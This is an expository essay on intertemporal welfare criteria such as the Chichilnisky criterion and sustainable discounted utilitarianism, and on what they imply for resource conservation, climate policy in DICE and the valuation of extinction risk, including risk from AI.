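The lower threshold is θδ. Suppose a generation consumes one unit of a stock that its successors would otherwise preserve. This adds θδ to the score, measured in units of marginal utility. If nobody replaces the unit, output falls by f′(k) in every later year, which lowers the discounted part of the score by θf′(k) and the long-run part by (1 − θ)f′(k), a total of f′(k). The generation therefore preserves the stock as long as f′(k) is at least θδ.

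The range of protected stocks can be wide. If output is proportional to the square root of the stock, the stock at the 1.5% level is four times the size of the stock at the 3% level and produces twice as much.

The long-run term protects what people inherit but never makes them build up more than a discounting planner would. Even with θ close to zero, a society with a small stock stops at the 3% level. If a generation saved more, its successors would consume the addition. Asheim and Ekeland find this result attractive because people make sacrifices for descendants who would otherwise be worse off than they are, but have no unlimited duty to save for descendants who will be richer.

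The result also depends on what generations expect of each other. If everyone expects later generations to run the stock down to the 3% level, conserving it now is pointless, and the discounted outcome is an equilibrium too. Asheim and Ekeland exclude it by assuming that each generation settles on an equilibrium that is nearly the best available and expects its successors to do the same. When people also value the stock itself, Ekeland and colleagues found a continuum of equilibria with different long-run stocks. They did not single one out, so their analysis does not show that the generations would reach the green golden rule.

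### The far but finite future

Asheim and Ekeland raise a more basic objection. Almost everyone who will ever live will live in the far but finite future, and neither part of the criterion protects these people by itself. At δ = 3% and θ = 0.5, a policy that reduced utility from 1 to 0 between year 500 and year 1,000,000, with full recovery afterward, would lower the score by less than a millionth. The long-run term would not change, because the policy affects a finite number of generations.

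They reply that equilibrium behaviour links the near future to the infinite future. If one generation runs down a protected stock for a short-term gain, later generations will not rebuild it, so the damage lasts into the infinite future and lowers the criterion's long-run term. Generations that prevent this damage also protect everyone in between.

This works for losses that would otherwise be permanent, but it does little for people who face a long but temporary harm, such as a pollutant that causes illness for ten thousand years and then decays. The long-run term gives no reason to prevent such a harm, and discounting gives very little if the harm begins centuries from now.

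### Criteria that give up something else

Other criteria avoid time inconsistency by weakening strong Pareto. Under Geir Asheim and Tapan Mitra's *sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, the present generation's utility counts only if the present is no better off than the future. A generation that enriched itself by running down a resource would add nothing to the score. But a gain to a generation already better off than its descendants also doesn't count, even if it harms no one.

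*Rank-discounted utilitarianism*, from Stéphane Zuber and Asheim, discounts generations by how well off they are instead of when they live. The worst-off generation gets the most weight, and each better-off generation gets less. This treats generations equally, since swapping two of them leaves the ranking by welfare unchanged. If utility rises over time, the worst-off generations are also the earliest, and the criterion matches ordinary discounting. It violates strong Pareto because a generation with infinitely many others below it gets no weight.

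Both criteria assign a number to each stream they rank, and neither is a dictatorship of the present or of the future. Asheim and Ekeland report that, in the same growth model, both have best plans that later generations would want to continue. At δ = 3%, people build up a small stock to the 3% level and preserve any larger stock in full. The generations in the Chichilnisky game come close to this only when θ is near zero. For someone who mainly wants a workable rule for conserving resources, giving up strong Pareto seems better than giving up a best plan.

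Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, uses the long-run (Cesàro) average as the whole criterion. This criterion treats generations equally and is continuous. To avoid Diamond's impossibility theorem, Nakamura weakens strong Pareto so that it applies only when every generation gains by at least some fixed amount.

Two further conditions single out the average. The first is that adding the same amount to one generation's utility in two streams must not change their ranking. Together with equal treatment, this implies that moving a unit of utility from one generation to another makes no difference, so a planner can even out the first T generations without changing the value of the stream. The second condition lets the planner compare two streams by giving every generation after T the average utility of the first T, provided that the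 ranking is the same for all large T. The two streams then rank by their averages.

Unlike the lim inf, the average is additive, since it gives each alternating stream 0.5 and their sum 1. But it is still a dictatorship of the future, so, like the green golden rule, it gives no reason to restore a forest sooner rather than later.

Some streams have no long-run average. For example, if a stream alternates between blocks of 1s and 0s, with each block twice as long as the one before, its running average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Nakamura extends the criterion to such streams using generalised limits called Banach limits, and derives upper and lower bounds on the value of each stream. Where the bounds differ, the axioms do not determine the exact value. The proof that these extensions exist again relies on the Hahn–Banach theorem.

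## What do these criteria imply for climate policy and for the risk of extinction, including from AI?

Carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet for centuries, so climate policy is a natural place to try a criterion that gives weight to the very long run. *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) applies the Chichilnisky criterion in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the world economy and the climate. In DICE, production causes emissions, emissions raise temperatures, and warming reduces output. The planner chooses what share of emissions to eliminate each decade.

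### The Chichilnisky criterion in a climate model

A computer cannot optimise over an infinite future, so Botzen and colleagues used utility in the model's last period as the long-run term. They kept δ at the model's usual 1.5% and tried ever smaller values of θ, the weight on the discounted sum.

| Criterion | Emissions eliminated in 2015 | In 2105 | Warming in 2195 | Output in 2195 ($ trillion) |
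|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard discounting | 16% | 44% | 3.47°C | 781 |
| θ = 10⁻⁹ | 18% | 46% | 3.27°C | 799 |
| No discounting | 25% | 67% | 2.36°C | 815 |
| θ = 10⁻¹⁰ | 5% | 100% | 2.31°C | 318 |
| θ = 10⁻¹¹ | 100% | 100% | 0.94°C | 322 |
| Green golden rule (θ = 0) | 100% | 100% | 0.94°C | 322 |

Policy hardly changes until θ falls to about a billionth. When Botzen and colleagues gave the last of the model's 60 periods a weight of 1/60, they got the same results as under standard discounting. (Plain-text copies of the paper drop the superscripts, so 0.1⁹, 0.1¹⁰ and 0.1¹¹ look like 0.19, 0.110 and 0.111.)

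These tiny numbers do not mean that people must care a billion times more about the far future than about the present. The discounted part adds up utilities over many periods, while the long-run part is the utility of a single period, so the two are not on the same scale. People in the last period are also rich, so with the model's η of 2, protecting a small part of their consumption adds little to their utility.

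At θ = 10⁻¹⁰, the planner postpones the sacrifice, as the theory predicts. It eliminates only 5% of emissions in 2015, less than under standard discounting, and all of them around 2100. The generations in between get little protection, and Botzen and colleagues consider this a possible reason to prefer zero discounting. Lowering the discount rate δ can even weaken climate policy. At θ = 10⁻¹¹, cutting δ from 1.5% to 0.1% raises warming in 2195 from 0.94°C to 1.66°C, because the discounted sum grows and the last period has less influence.

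The last period is a poor substitute for an infinite future. Botzen and colleagues date it to 2200, although sixty decades starting in 2005 would end around 2600. Both dates fall in the far but finite future, which the original criterion neglects. They found the same results when they used the second-to-last period instead, but this doesn't show what would happen over an infinite horizon.

The output figures are a more serious problem. The green golden rule should maximise final utility, which in DICE depends only on consumption, yet output in 2195 is 59% lower than under standard discounting. Climate damage cannot explain this, because under the model's damage formula, limiting warming to 0.94°C instead of 3.47°C saves only about 3% of output. Neither can saving rates, which are the same in every run. The undiscounted run and the run at θ = 10⁻¹⁰ have almost the same warming, but the first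 produces $815 trillion and the second $318 trillion. The last two rows of the table have identical emissions cuts and temperatures, but their outputs in 2105 are $150 trillion and $213 trillion. Either the output figures are wrong or the software did not find the best plan, so the 0.94°C result is weak evidence of what the green golden rule recommends.

### A criterion that responds to the risk of decline

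In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, Dietz and Asheim (2011) found large effects without extreme weights. Their criterion differs from standard discounting only if people might become poorer. This is unlikely in the DICE model, where consumption per head without climate damage rises from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105.

To allow for worse outcomes, Dietz and Asheim ran the model with 1,000 random combinations of eight uncertain parameters. They gave strong warming a higher probability than Nordhaus had, and made damage rise more steeply at high temperatures. Using δ = 2%, they compared two limits on carbon dioxide with doing nothing. The table gives the average benefit of each limit as an equivalent permanent change in consumption.

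| Limit on carbon dioxide | Sustainable discounted utilitarianism | Standard discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the pre-industrial level | +4.70% | +0.20% |
| One and a half times the pre-industrial level | +3.83% | −0.67% |

A few catastrophic cases produce most of these gains. For the looser limit, 95% of the combinations give a benefit of 0.72% or less under sustainable discounted utilitarianism, far below the average. The rare declines count for more because Dietz and Asheim evaluated each possible future separately and then averaged the results, rather than averaging across futures first. At δ = 2%, even the best policy under their criterion lets yearly emissions rise for at least a century.

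### How much weight should the long run get?

The axioms do not fix the value of θ, and the DICE results show how much can depend on it. Chichilnisky (2009), in *Avoiding Extinction*, proposed a way to set the weight on the long run. Suppose a planner maximises discounted utility but must also keep long-run utility at or above some survival level. The shadow price of this constraint is the discounted utility the planner would gain if the required level were one unit lower. Chichilnisky sets the long-run weight equal to this shadow price and describes it as the marginal utility of a resource at the point of extinction.

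The forest in the previous section, which dies out unless people limit felling, is an example. At δ = 3%, saving it reduces discounted utility by about 0.14 per unit of long-run utility, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.87. But this is just the threshold already found, below which the criterion favours saving the forest. The planner must decide that the forest has to survive before calculating the weight, so the weight cannot justify the decision.

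The shadow price can also be zero. If a depleted forest can regrow, the planner can meet the constraint by restoring it in the distant future, and the longer the planner waits, the closer the discounted cost gets to zero. Chichilnisky's proof does not cover this case because it treats the infinite future as a finite list of periods, in which a requirement on the last period has a definite cost. The paper also states that a best plan exists if there is a limit on how fast consumption can change, but the planner can still gain by waiting, because a recovery that starts in two hundred years need not be faster than one that starts in a hundred.

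Botzen and colleagues argued that a stable climate would be extremely valuable to people about to lose it, which would justify a θ close to zero. They acknowledged that this argument does not give an exact value for θ.

### Discounting only for extinction

Another approach is to discount later generations only for the chance that they will never exist. If the extinction hazard is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving another century, so welfare a century from now gets that weight. The Stern Review defended its utility discount rate of 0.1% this way.

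The argument for this approach starts from a planner who does not know which person they will be. With infinitely many possible people, the planner cannot have an equal chance of being each of them, because equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity. The planner can instead assume an equal chance of being each person *given that* the person's generation comes to exist. This works if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. If utility is also bounded, total expected utility is finite, and the planner can compare plans without pure time preference. The plans also stay consistent over time, because surviving another century raises the weights on all later dates by the same factor.

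Like any discounted sum, the result is still a dictatorship of the present by Chichilnisky's definition. A long-run term reappears if humanity has some chance of surviving forever. Suppose that chance is 10%. If humanity survives forever, infinitely many people live after any given date and only finitely many before it, so the planner can count only long-run utility in that case. Expected utility then puts 90% of the weight on a sum over generations and 10% on the long run, which is the Chichilnisky criterion with θ = 0.9. So θ is the probability that humanity eventually goes extinct. The chance of surviving forever may be close to zero, however, because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and other hazards would remain even if people left it.

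### A worked example of extinction risk

An example, not taken from the literature, shows how the Chichilnisky criterion values preventing extinction. Suppose utility is 1 in every year that humanity survives and 0 after extinction. The table compares three improvements at δ = 3%. Its last column counts 25-year generations without discounting, up to 10,000.

| Improvement | Discounted average | Long-run utility | Score at θ = 0.5 | Undiscounted sum |
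|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve a constant hazard from 0.2% to 0.1% a year | +0.030 | 0 | +0.015 | About +20 |
| Cut a one-off risk now from 10% to 9%, with safety afterwards | +0.010 | +0.010 | +0.010 | +100 |
| Make the same cut in a one-off risk 500 years away | +0.000000004 | +0.010 | +0.005 | About +100 |

Halving a constant extinction hazard doubles humanity's expected future from 500 years to 1,000. Long-run utility does not change, because humanity eventually dies out under any constant hazard, so the whole gain under the Chichilnisky criterion comes from its discounted part.

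If the risk of extinction is one-off, survivors are safe forever. Cutting an immediate risk by one percentage point then raises both the discounted part and the long-run part of the criterion by 0.01, so the value of the cut doesn't depend on θ. If the danger is 500 years away, the same cut adds almost nothing to the discounted part but still adds 0.01 to the long-run part. A planner who only discounts would place almost no value on it, while a planner who uses the Chichilnisky criterion with θ = 0.5 would value it about half as much as the same cut in an immediate risk.

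The Chichilnisky criterion gives weight to permanent outcomes without making the stakes astronomical. Its score runs from 0 to 1, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point can never raise the score by more than 0.01, whether the future would contain ten thousand generations or ten billion. By contrast, adding up utilities without discounting makes the stakes grow with every generation included.

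But this protection is fragile. Suppose that after the one-off risk humanity still faces a hazard of 0.001% a year. It could expect to survive for another 100,000 years, but long-run utility would be zero, as if it died out tomorrow. If the hazard instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, humanity would have about an 87% chance of surviving forever. The value of the long-run term thus depends on whether the hazard falls towards zero fast enough, which nobody can establish from today's evidence.

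### Valuing the risk from AI

The same assumptions about the far future matter in arguments about extinction from advanced AI. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that our choices today matter most for their effects on the far future. If later people count fully and there may be trillions of them, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk can outweigh large benefits to people alive now. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this argument would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

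The philosopher David Thorstad objects that the astronomical values depend on risk falling very low once the present danger has passed. Suppose humanity faces the same extinction risk r in every century, and count each century it survives as 1. The expected total is (1 − r)/r, or 4 centuries at a risk of 20% and 49 at a risk of 2%. Halving the risk for this century alone adds half a century in both cases, and removing it entirely adds only one. The gain becomes enormous only if later centuries are much safer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which studies whether faster science is worth its dangers, points out that a persistent risk also acts as a discount rate.

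Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Having children can partly offset people's own mortality, but not extinction. In a family line of constant size, each death is matched by a birth, so the risk of extinction is the only remaining reason to discount in Growiec and Prettner's model.

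Whether this follows depends on what the investment achieves. In the example with centuries, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds 0.5 centuries when the usual risk is 2%, but only 0.05 when it is 20%, which supports their conclusion. But halving this century's risk is worth the same in both cases, so the paradox disappears if a given investment removes a fixed share of the risk.

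The economist Charles Jones makes a case for spending on AI safety that doesn't rely on the far future. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), he discounts people's own future utility at about 1% a year and gives future generations no weight. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of output per head.

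Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, half of which spending could remove. Spending a full year's output would eliminate half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year, or 29.5% if the planner also counts one future generation as large as the present population. Jones then varied the assumptions in 10 million simulations. The best amount averaged 8.1% of output but was zero in a third of the simulations, typically because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

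In 2024 Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth from AI. Jones's simple model assumes constant discounting and no population growth, according to a forum summary, *‘The AI Dilemma’*. If utility has an upper limit, even infinite consumption adds little to it, so only small risks are worth taking. But Jones found that if AI also lowers mortality, large extinction risks could be acceptable even at low discount rates, because mortality and extinction both affect how long people live (quoted by himaginary, 2023, in *AIジレンマ*).

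*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025, revised April 2026) studies a similar trade-off with discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. Its planner can keep growth at 1.75% a year or accept AI that takes over major decisions and speeds up growth. With growth of 30%, δ = 3% and η = 1.5, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (The paper's text gives 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028.) At η = 1, where utility has no upper limit, the acceptable risk is 45%.

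These results also depend on how well off people already are. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the subsistence level, at which utility is zero. Their figures fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. At η = 1.5, that puts people today within 0.5% of the highest possible utility, so they have almost nothing to gain from growth. With a starting level of 100 times subsistence, the same formula gives an acceptable risk of about 6% instead of 0.28%.

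One search of arXiv found no study that values AI risk with the Chichilnisky criterion, but the criterion is easy to apply to this model. At η = 1.5, long-run utility approaches the same upper limit with or without AI, provided humanity survives. AI therefore adds nothing to the long-run term, while extinction reduces it to zero. At θ = 0.5, the acceptable immediate risk falls from 0.28% to about 0.14%.

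The criterion makes a much greater difference when extinction is certain but delayed. At δ = 3%, the discounting planner accepts AI that will certainly cause extinction if extinction comes at least 196 years later. At δ = 0.2%, the minimum delay is 3,567 years. A planner who gives the long run more than about 0.3% of the weight would reject this AI however long the delay, if humanity would survive forever without it.
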